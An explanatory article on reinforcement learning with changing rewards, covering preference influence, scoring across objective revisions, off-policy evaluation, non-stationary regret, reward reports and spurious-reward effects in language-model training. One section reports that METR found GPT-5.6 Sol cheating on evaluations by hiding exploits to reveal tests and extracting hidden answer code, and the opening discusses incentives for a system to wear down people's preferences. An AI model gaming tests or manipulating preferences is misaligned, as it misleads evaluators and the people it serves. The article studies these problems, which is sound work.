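Armstrong and colleagues ask how an agent should learn a reward that is already correct. People's preferences can also change, sometimes because of what the system does. The dynamic-reward model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the single reward R of a standard reinforcement learning task with a family of rewards R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences and can change in response to the system's actions. The same event can therefore have different values as θ changes. The paper argues that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence on people in this setting.

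Suppose the household minds the noise on route B, as in Version 3, but would get used to it after five noisy trips and then rate routes by Version 2. The robot has ten deliveries to make, and each row totals the returns differently.

| Preferences used for scoring | Always route C | Always route B |
|---|---|---|
| Those held before the first trip | 20 | 10 |
| Those held at each trip | 20 | 25 |
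| Those held after the last trip | 20 | 40 |

The earlier preferences favour route C, while the later preferences and the preferences held at each trip favour route B. If getting used to the noise took eight trips, route B would earn 16 by the preferences held at each trip, and only the later preferences would favour it.

Using the earlier preferences removes any reason for the robot to change people's minds, but it also ignores preferences that changed for good reasons. The robot would keep avoiding the bedroom after the sleeper had moved out. It would also put the household's first, thoughtless rule ahead of anything the household learned by living with the results.

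Scoring each trip by the preferences held at the time seems more respectful because no past or future self overrules anyone's current wishes, but a robot that plans ahead can still accept five bad nights for the sleeper in return for easier scores later. A robot that considered only the next trip would have no such incentive and would choose route C. However, it would also refuse any temporary inconvenience that the household would gladly accept for a lasting benefit.

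One reason to use the later preferences is that people often decide in hindsight that they used to be mistaken. But using them also gives the robot the strongest incentive to make people easy to please. The 40 points for route B don't show whether the sleeper came to enjoy the nights or just gave up complaining.

A person's choices can change while their preferences stay the same, because they may still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that an observer can recover such a person's values by counting how often they choose each option, if the person's estimates settle on a fixed truth and the randomness in their choices stays at a known level. When the preferences themselves change, the same count can give values that the person never held. Under the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choices, the household picks C over B 73% of the time while it follows Version 3 and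 12% of the time once it follows Version 2. If the observer pools equal numbers of choices from both periods, the household picks C 42.5% of the time overall, which implies that it prefers B by 0.3 points. It preferred C by 1 point in the first period and B by 2 points in the second.

The counterfactual remedy uses a fourth standard, the preferences people would have had without the system. The robot could not gain by wearing the sleeper down, and it would still respond if the sleeper moved out for an unrelated reason. However, it would have to guess what a household without a robot would want and disregard whatever the household learned from having one, such as the need for a vase penalty, which the household added only after the robot broke the vase.

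## Comparing scores after the objective has been revised

A training curve that spans a revision combines scores from two different measures. The household's robot learned route B under Version 2 and scored 4. After the household added the noise penalty, the robot learned route C and scored 2. Its score has halved, although it now takes the route the household prefers.

### Four scores instead of two

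To separate learning from the change of measure, an engineer can freeze a copy of the old policy before retraining starts, then score both policies on both objectives. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) offers a convenient notation, in which J_g(π) is the expected return of policy π when the goal g sets the weights of the reward's components. For the robot, with J₂ for Version 2 and J₃ for Version 3, the four scores are:

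| Policy | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old (route B) | 4 | 1 |
| New (route C) | 2 | 2 |

The headline figures are the 4 at the top left and the 2 at the bottom right. The engineer can get from one to the other by changing the measure first and the policy second:

J₃(C) − J₂(B) = [J₃(B) − J₂(B)] + [J₃(C) − J₃(B)] = −3 + 1 = −2.

On this split, the new measure accounts for −3 and learning for +1. Changing the policy first gives

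J₃(C) − J₂(B) = [J₂(C) − J₂(B)] + [J₃(C) − J₂(C)] = −2 + 0 = −2,

so that learning accounts for −2 and the measure for nothing.

Both splits are valid, because they judge the retraining by different standards. By the household's present standard, the move from B to C gained a point. By its old standard, the same move lost 2 points, since C takes two more steps. The splits would agree if the revision had changed both routes' returns by the same amount, but the noise penalty takes 3 points from B and none from C. Averaging the splits gives −1.5 for the measure and −0.5 for learning, which suggests that retraining did slight harm, a result that matches neither the present standard nor the old one.

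The overall figure of −2 doesn't show any of this. A revision can also make a robot appear to improve. If the household later drops the step penalty from Version 3, a robot on route C goes from 2 to 10 points without learning anything.

The comparison under the current objective, 2 against 1, is the most useful one for deciding whether to install the new policy. It is also the least sensitive to how the formula is written. Learned rewards have no natural zero point, so a retrained reward model might add 100 to every score on the new objective. The measure's share in the first split would then be +97 instead of −3, while learning's share would still be +1.

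Regret also doesn't depend on the zero point. Route B has a regret of 0 on Version 2, and route C has a regret of 0 on Version 3, so each robot did as well as its objective allowed. The headline score fell because the best achievable return fell from 4 to 2. But an engineer can calculate regret only when the best policy is known, which is rare outside small examples. The four scores require only test runs.

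Some researchers add measures that are defined independently of the reward. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trains a controller to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart by minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Because the cost function may vary between experiments, the paper also reports how many steps the pole takes to come within 10 degrees of upright and stay there. This step count has the same meaning under any cost function, but it leaves out the cart's position, which the cost function includes.

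Even with a fixed cost function, summing and averaging the costs can rank controllers differently. In this system an ordinary step has a cost of 0.01, and hitting the end of the track has a cost of 1 and ends the attempt. A controller that keeps the cart safe for 400 steps but never raises the pole has a total cost of 4, while one that crashes on the tenth step has a total of only 1.09. Their average costs per step are 0.01 and 0.109, so the safe controller does better on that measure. The designers report the average for this reason, and the four scores also need to be summarised the same way.

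### Relabelling old attempts

If the robot stored the counts that Version 3 needs, the engineer can recalculate the returns for its old trips on route B without new test runs. This works because the reward formula doesn't affect what happens when the robot turns left at the stairs.

Relabelled attempts can also be used as training data. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes this for agents that receive a goal g as an instruction. An attempt stored as (g, s₁, a₁, r₁, …) becomes (g′, s₁, a₁, R(s₂, g′), …), where R(s₂, g′) is the reward for reaching state s₂ when the goal is g′. In the most common version, hindsight experience replay, g′ is a goal that the attempt happened to achieve. For example, if a robot was told to go to the study but ended up in the kitchen, its attempt becomes a successful example of going to the kitchen.

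A revised objective leaves less choice of label, because the household has already decided what the new one must be. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* examines the hindsight method when the label being swapped is a set of preference weights instead of a goal.

Relabelling matters most for off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored attempts by earlier policies as well as from fresh ones. Suppose the robot's memory holds equal numbers of trips on route B from before and after the noise penalty. If the old trips keep their labels, half the trips are labelled 4 and half are labelled 1, so the robot estimates B at 2.5. Route C is worth 2, so the robot keeps taking B past the bedroom. If every trip is relabelled, the estimate for B drops to 1 and the robot switches to C.

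To learn from human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh behaviour, because these work better with a reward model that keeps changing. However, on-policy algorithms need far more experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) instead used an off-policy algorithm and relabelled its entire memory after each update of the reward model, so it could reuse everything the agent had done. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also relabels stored experience, using a reward model trained on a language model's preferences.

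*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts training with low-quality attempts, all labelled with a reward of zero. Performance on a simulated walking task was worse when those labels stayed at zero throughout training than when they were updated to match the reward model, probably because the bias in the first labels never faded. This was a single task, but the result is consistent with the calculation about the robot's memory.

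### Estimating a policy that has not run yet

Relabelling old attempts gives the old policy's scores on both objectives, but not the new policy's scores, because the old policy chose the actions in those attempts. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new policy would perform, which is useful when a trial would be slow or dangerous.

The basic method, importance weighting, counts each recorded attempt more heavily if the new policy would make the same choice more often than the old one did. For n attempts with a single choice a each and reward r, the estimate is

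V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ)] rᵢ,

where π(a) is the probability that a policy chooses a. Suppose the old robot picked its route at random, taking A on 10% of trips, B on 80% and C on 10%. The engineer wants to know what a robot that always takes C would earn under Version 3. Each recorded trip on C gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the others get 0. If 10 of 100 trips used C, and each is worth 2 points, the estimate is 10 × 10 × 2 / 100 = 2, which is correct.

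The estimate is usually wrong because the number of trips on C varies by chance. With 7 trips on C the estimate is 1.4, and with 13 it is 2.6, and neither count is unusual for 100 trips. If the old robot took C on only 1% of trips, each such trip has a weight of 100. There is then a 37% chance that none of the 100 trips is on C, which makes the estimate 0. One trip on C gives the right answer of 2, two give 4 and three give 6. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many sets of records, but the household has only one set.

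*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) points out that a deterministic new policy, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, makes this worse. Each weight is then either zero or the inverse of the old policy's probability of making the new policy's choice, and the effective number of attempts falls sharply wherever the old policy rarely made that choice. In the example, a file of 100 trips contains about ten useful ones, or just one.

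If the old policy never made a choice, more data from that policy doesn't help evaluate it. A robot fully trained on Version 2 always takes B, so its records contain nothing about C, and the formula returns 0 however many trips the robot makes. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats fully deterministic records as harder than the usual case, in which only some choices are missing. An engineer who expects the objective to change therefore has a reason to let the robot occasionally take other routes, even though this slightly lowers the current score.

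A rough prediction of the missing return can reduce the effect of chance. Suppose a model of the house predicts that route C returns 1.8 under Version 3. A doubly robust estimate starts from this prediction and uses the weights only to correct its error, which is 0.2 on each trip. If the old robot takes C 10% of the time, 5 trips on C in 100 give an estimate of 1.8 + 5 × 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 1.9, and 15 trips give 2.1, whereas plain weighting would give 1 and 3. If there are no trips on C, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

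Long attempts cause a further problem, because the weights of the separate choices multiply. Suppose an attempt has 50 steps, and at each one the old policy has a 90% chance of choosing what the new policy would choose. Only about 0.5% of the old attempts match the new policy all the way through, and each of these gets a weight of 194. As *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) notes, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product by weighting single steps instead of whole attempts. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines the weight as

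w(s, a) = d(s, a) / q(s, a),

where d is how often the new policy would be in state s and take action a, with later steps discounted, and q is the same frequency in the records. A step through the hall now counts however the robot got there. The frequencies have to be estimated too, though, and q must be above zero wherever d is. Where it isn't, the records cannot settle what that step would contribute unless the engineer adds further assumptions.

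### One model, three scores

Sometimes the behaviour stays the same and only the scoring rule is in dispute. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to half. Testers estimate it by giving the model software tasks that take people from minutes to a day.

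GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

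| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but the model was the same in all three rows, so none of the difference comes from learning. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

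Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are discarded and 70% if they count as success. If it cheats all ten times, the rates are 0%, undefined and 100%. Similarly, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

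None of the treatments measures how well the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure understates that ability if the model would have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as a success overstates it if the model couldn't have. Discarding the cheating attempts gives an accurate measure only if the model, working honestly, would have done about as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful, since a model might cheat most on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly.

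The standard rule does allow comparisons with other models scored the same way. The news site Transformer reports in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* that 11.3 hours is roughly on par with the score of Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. But METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, so the rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score more. METR also says that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats. It judged the model's abilities partly from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that those abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

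### When the objective keeps changing

The four scores compare a policy from before a revision with one from after it. If a household keeps revising its rule, there is no final version to test the learner on, so researchers judge the learner by the reward it earned along the way. Padakandla (2020) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* that a fixed policy may not be the best one when the reward function changes.

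Static regret compares the learner's total with that of the best single policy. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, argue that dynamic regret, which compares it with the best sequence of policies, is much more meaningful here. In expectation it is

Σₜ [max_π fₜ(π) − fₜ(πₜ)],

where fₜ(π) is the expected return of policy π under the objective in force at round t, and πₜ is the policy the learner used.

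Suppose the robot makes ten trips under each of Versions 1, 2 and 3. The best possible total is 60 + 40 + 20 = 120.

| Robot | Total return | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 80 | 40 |
| Always takes B | 90 | 30 |
| Always takes C | 60 | 60 |
| Takes the best route, but three trips late after each revision | 108 | 12 |
| Switches to the best route at once | 120 | 0 |

The last robot's return per trip falls from 6 to 4 to 2, which would look like steady decline on a plot, but no robot could have done better. The fourth robot beats the best fixed route by 18 points, so its static regret would be negative and would not reflect its delays.

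The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on how much the objective changes. One measure of this is the variation budget, the sum over successive rounds of the largest change in any policy's expected return. The robot's budget is 8, with 5 from the vase penalty and 3 from the noise penalty. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) points out that the same budget can allow a few sudden changes or a slow drift.

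Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary learner over different lengths of time, using the shorter runs to look for larger changes. In most settings its regret grows no faster than the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, L is the number of changes plus one, and Δ is the variation budget. This growth rate is optimal, and the algorithm needs no prior information about how often or how much the objective will change.

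The rate leaves out constants and logarithms, which Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) include in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000, but by their formula MASTER's upper bound on regret is at least 44 million. The bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. They also proved that the algorithm's tests for change cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, which would take a robot making one delivery a minute more than 2,300 years. In their simulations, methods built on established techniques for detecting sudden changes consistently outperformed MASTER. If the objective keeps drifting at a rate that never shrinks towards zero, no algorithm can stop regret from growing in proportion to time.

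A learner that detects a change must also determine how much of its old estimates to keep. Many algorithms restart by setting every estimate to the highest possible value, so that the learner tries everything again. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising each old estimate only by the most that the true value could have changed. If rewards have moved by at most 3 points in total and a robot had valued a route at 2, it restarts that route at 5, while routes with very low estimates stay unattractive. This method requires knowing the variation budget. Combined with better timing, partial restarts like this cut dynamic regret by 74% in one simulated environment and 91% in another, compared with scheduled, complete restarts.

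Nonaka and colleagues trigger a restart when the reward falls. This method misses revisions that improve an option the agent isn't using. Suppose the robot is taking route C under Version 3 when the sleeper moves out and the household gives the vase away. Route A is now worth 6 points, but C still returns 2, so the robot doesn't restart and its dynamic regret grows by 4 points a trip. The household could avoid this by telling the robot about the revision.

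Dynamic regret also treats each version of the objective as correct while it is in force, so the robot that switched at once had zero dynamic regret, even though it broke a vase on each of its first ten trips. If the revisions were corrections and Version 3 describes what the household wanted all along, the same robot earned 40 of a possible 60 points, so its regret is 20.

### Agents that never stop learning

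*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if none of its best agents ever stops learning. The definition depends on a chosen set of basic behaviours, called a basis, such as all the policies a particular neural network can represent. Learning means switching among members of the basis in response to experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always acts exactly as one member would.

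In one experiment, a grid world switched among ten sets of rules and rewards without any signal to the agent, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. A Q-learning agent that always adjusted its estimates by the same fraction collected more reward on average than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. Shrinking adjustments are standard when the objective is fixed, because they let the estimates settle.

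Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "take A", "take B" and "take C", and the household keeps switching between versions, the best robot has to keep switching too. If the basis also contains "read the current version on the kitchen noticeboard and take the best route for it", one fixed policy is enough. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, arguing that computing resources and the agent's design usually limit the reasonable choices of basis. For the household, this suggests asking whether the robot already knows how to follow each new rule.

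Even without a final test, the engineer can freeze a policy at each revision and score every frozen policy on every version. Three versions give nine scores, but an ordinary training curve contains only three of them: 6 for route A on Version 1, 4 for route B on Version 2 and 2 for route C on Version 3.

### Keeping a record of the revisions

These comparisons are possible only if somebody kept the old formula, policy and attempts. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for systems that people keep updating after release. Its six sections cover basic details of the system, the intent behind the reward, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance.

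The section on intent separates performance metrics, which designers include in the reward or use to tune the system, from oversight metrics, which people watch but leave out of the reward. Designers have to explain why they left out each oversight metric. The count of broken vases was an oversight metric in Version 1 and became part of the reward in Version 2. A low count is weaker evidence after that change, so the date of the change matters.

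Other entries cover how the designers measure each part of the reward, whether that method has changed, and which events should prompt a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. A changelog lists each update, its date and the reason. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference from other machine learning documentation, which usually describes a system at one moment.

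*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. The report raises questions including which metrics counted as success, how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that regulators will eventually use such reports to certify systems. Both papers are proposals, and neither offers evidence that the reports lead to better decisions.

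The template doesn't explicitly require scoring old policies on new objectives, but the changelog is a natural place to record those scores. The household's entry for its last revision might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Version 2 to Version 3: subtract 3 for noise by the bedroom |
| Reason | A correction: the noise had bothered the sleeper from the start |
| Frozen policies | One copy from before retraining (route B), one from after (route C) |
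| Scores on Versions 2 and 3 | Old policy 4 and 1; new policy 2 and 2 |
| Measurement | The sleeper reports noise each morning; nobody recorded it before this revision |
| Excluded attempts | None; a trip that the robot abandons counts as a failed delivery |
| Stored data | Positions, step and vase counts, and the probability of each route on each trip |
| Next review | After any new complaint, or in six months |

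The policy's action probabilities are easy to overlook because calculating a return doesn't require them. But an engineer needs them, or a frozen policy from which to recover them, to compute the importance weights for the next revision.

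## Using control runs to find out what the reward taught

Even when the objective stays fixed, a higher score after training doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement. The score may have risen because the system explores less, because training strengthened a behavior it already had, or because the test was in its training data. A control run, which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, can separate these explanations.

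### Scores during training and afterwards

The return a system collects during training includes the results of its exploration. Suppose the delivery robot trains on Version 2, under which routes A, B and C return 1, 4 and 2. It takes route B on 80% of trips and picks a route at random on the rest, so it keeps learning about all three. Its average return is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.33 = 3.67. If an engineer freezes the policy and turns exploration off, the robot always takes route B and its average return is 4.

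The frozen score is the right one for predicting what the finished robot will do. If the robot will keep exploring in the house, the training return should be used instead, because the random trips will also affect the household, which will find a broken vase after one trip in 15.

Many training procedures reduce exploration over time, and the resulting rise in training return can be mistaken for learning. If the robot cuts its random choices from 20% to 5% of trips, its training return rises from 3.67 to 3.92, even though it preferred route B all along. Language models have a similar gap between the answers they sample during training, which vary by chance, and the frozen model's most likely answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots the two separately for this reason.

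A frozen policy also needs a test that doesn't share the training reward's faults. In one case cited in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two training runs with the same reward can produce very different results. Mao and colleagues trained the same language model checkpoint eight times with random rewards, changing only the seed. The average gain was 26.8 percentage points, but four of the eight runs produced nearly all of it. If half of all such runs succeed, a team that ran three would have a 12.5% chance of seeing only successes and the same chance of seeing only failures.

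A common rule of thumb gives the number of runs for each of two rewards as

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the team wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 5 points and δ is 10, four runs per reward are enough. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, σ was nearly 30 points, so detecting a difference of 30 points would take about 16 runs per reward and detecting one of 10 points about 144. The rule is rough when n is small or when runs either succeed or fail outright.

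Extra test questions make the score of one trained policy more precise, but they don't replace extra runs because they can't show what another seed would have produced. A short test still adds its own noise. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer to a problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

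| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Without that control run, a team would probably have credited all 29.1 points to the reward. But when Shao and colleagues trained models from two other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, the rewards unrelated to correctness produced little or no improvement and sometimes made the models worse.

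Shao and colleagues found signs that the two runs improved in different ways, so the model may have learned more from the correct reward than the remaining 7.7 points' worth.

The result is surprising because a coin toss contains no information about the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of a noisy reward by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct one doesn't. The average learning signal is proportional to J. For a fair coin, J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the policy should drift without getting better.

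A drifting policy can still improve, depending on the robot's habits before training. Suppose that training with coin tosses strengthens whatever the robot does most often. If the robot starts by taking route B on 80% of trips and choosing randomly on the rest, it ends up always taking B, and its return on Version 2 rises from 3.67 to 4. If it starts with the same preference for route A, it ends up always taking A, and its return falls from 1.27 to 1.

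### Which habit, and what strengthens it

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28% of those without. Training it with rewards decided by coin toss eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

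They also brought out the habit without any training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, as one would expect if Llama had no useful habit of this kind.

Code explains only some of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the required format only in answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers without Python still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

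One proposed explanation for how rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a model's habit is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm makes several small updates from each batch of answers. For every token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2, clipping blocks updates that would push it further out but allows those that would push it back.

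With random rewards, pushes up and down cancel out as long as the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stays within the clipping range. Outside that range, clipping removes the pushes further away and leaves only those back toward it. A token that starts at 85% can't exceed its upper limit of 102%, so clipping never pulls it down, but it does pull the token back up if its probability falls below 68%. Clipping pulls a token that starts at 2% back down if it rises above 2.4%. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write.

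When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs could still rise or fall by chance. By contrast, in repeated runs with the same model, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

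Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than their runs, because with random rewards the ordinary part is noise that partly cancels over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping accumulates if it stays in the same direction.

### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the model's training text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions, and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced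 any question.

This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

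Fresh arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways too. It requires one long calculation with an answer to many decimal places, so a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless there even if the model never memorised anything. Shao and colleagues' results on newer competition problems provide a useful check. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, or at most one or two questions.

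Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They took a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on spurious rewards and reset part of middle layers 18 to 20 to their values from before that training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that they classed as leaked, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. They concluded that these layers trigger retrieval of memorised answers.

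However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question can meet that condition because the model improved, or because the model solves it only some of the time. The second seems common, since the untrained model scored 78% on the supposedly leaked set when they retested it.

The largest drop, from 88% to 72%, was on another test, MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated too, but in Wu and colleagues' reconstruction test, Qwen completed only one of its 272 questions. The reset may therefore disrupt the things that training changed most, whether or not they involve memory.

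In a later test, Yan and colleagues weakened the suspected circuit only when a detector judged that a question was likely to trigger it. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. Those 19 answers probably depended on the circuit. The other 109 remained correct, either because they had another source or because the intervention was too weak.

### Does it depend on the strength of the model?

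Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps with random rewards, before the run without clipping broke down. A smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains, although it may also have seen the test problems. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

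This shows that contamination alone isn't enough to produce a gain, but a gain may still require it. Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama model they used and the stronger model it had learned from.

They support their argument with a calculation. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct ones a combined credit of n(1 − n/G) above the group's average. A coin toss gives them an average credit of zero, so the expected loss is

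n(G − n)/G.

In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, so a small loss doesn't show that the model is strong. In every case, the correct answers lose all the credit they should have received on average. The formula helps explain why training is steadier when nearly all answers are correct, but not why accuracy rises.

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the learner from the effect of the quality of its answers. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on a more selective mixture of texts. Both checkpoints received the same stored answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs per set of answers.

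| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so answer quality can't fully explain the difference. Gains also varied widely between runs. One run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% with the earlier checkpoint's answers, although the average gain was only 4.5 points.

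These problems were newly generated, so the model can't have memorised their answers. It may still have been trained on the same kind of problem, because the selective mixture included texts aimed at particular tasks. Mao and colleagues also found that, across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

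Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. With the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning still in place, one of 32 runs with random rewards started at 20.5% and ended at 68.5%. With the instruction also removed, no evaluation in any run exceeded 23%. The instruction apparently prompted the right kind of answer, and chance updates sometimes made that behaviour more reliable.

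The contamination of MATH-500 for this Qwen model seems well established, but it can't be the only cause of such gains, given the results on new problems. The role of clipping is still disputed. Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping in the February 2026 revision of their paper, despite contrary results from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to the algorithm and to how researchers measured them. No explanation yet predicts which seeds will succeed.

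### A new ability or an old one

All of these explanations assume that, before training, the model could already do some of what it later did reliably. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for training that draws out an existing ability. An elicited ability may be just as valuable to a user as a new one, but if training only elicits, more training on the same reward will stop helping once the model uses the ability reliably.

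The test that takes the least compute is to check whether a better prompt brings out the ability. An opening line about Python raised the MATH-500 score by 15 points, so at least that much improvement was available without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result by 19.4% compared with the default prompt.

The default prompt can also make the starting score too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. The model had never learned to use the template, and much of the apparent gain from training only returned its score to the level it reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few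 worked examples.

A stricter test lets the untrained model try several times. Its pass@16 score is the share of questions for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. If the untrained model solves a question on 10% of attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, chance of solving it at least once in 16. A trained model that solves the same question on 80% of first attempts may have learned only to choose an answer it could already produce.

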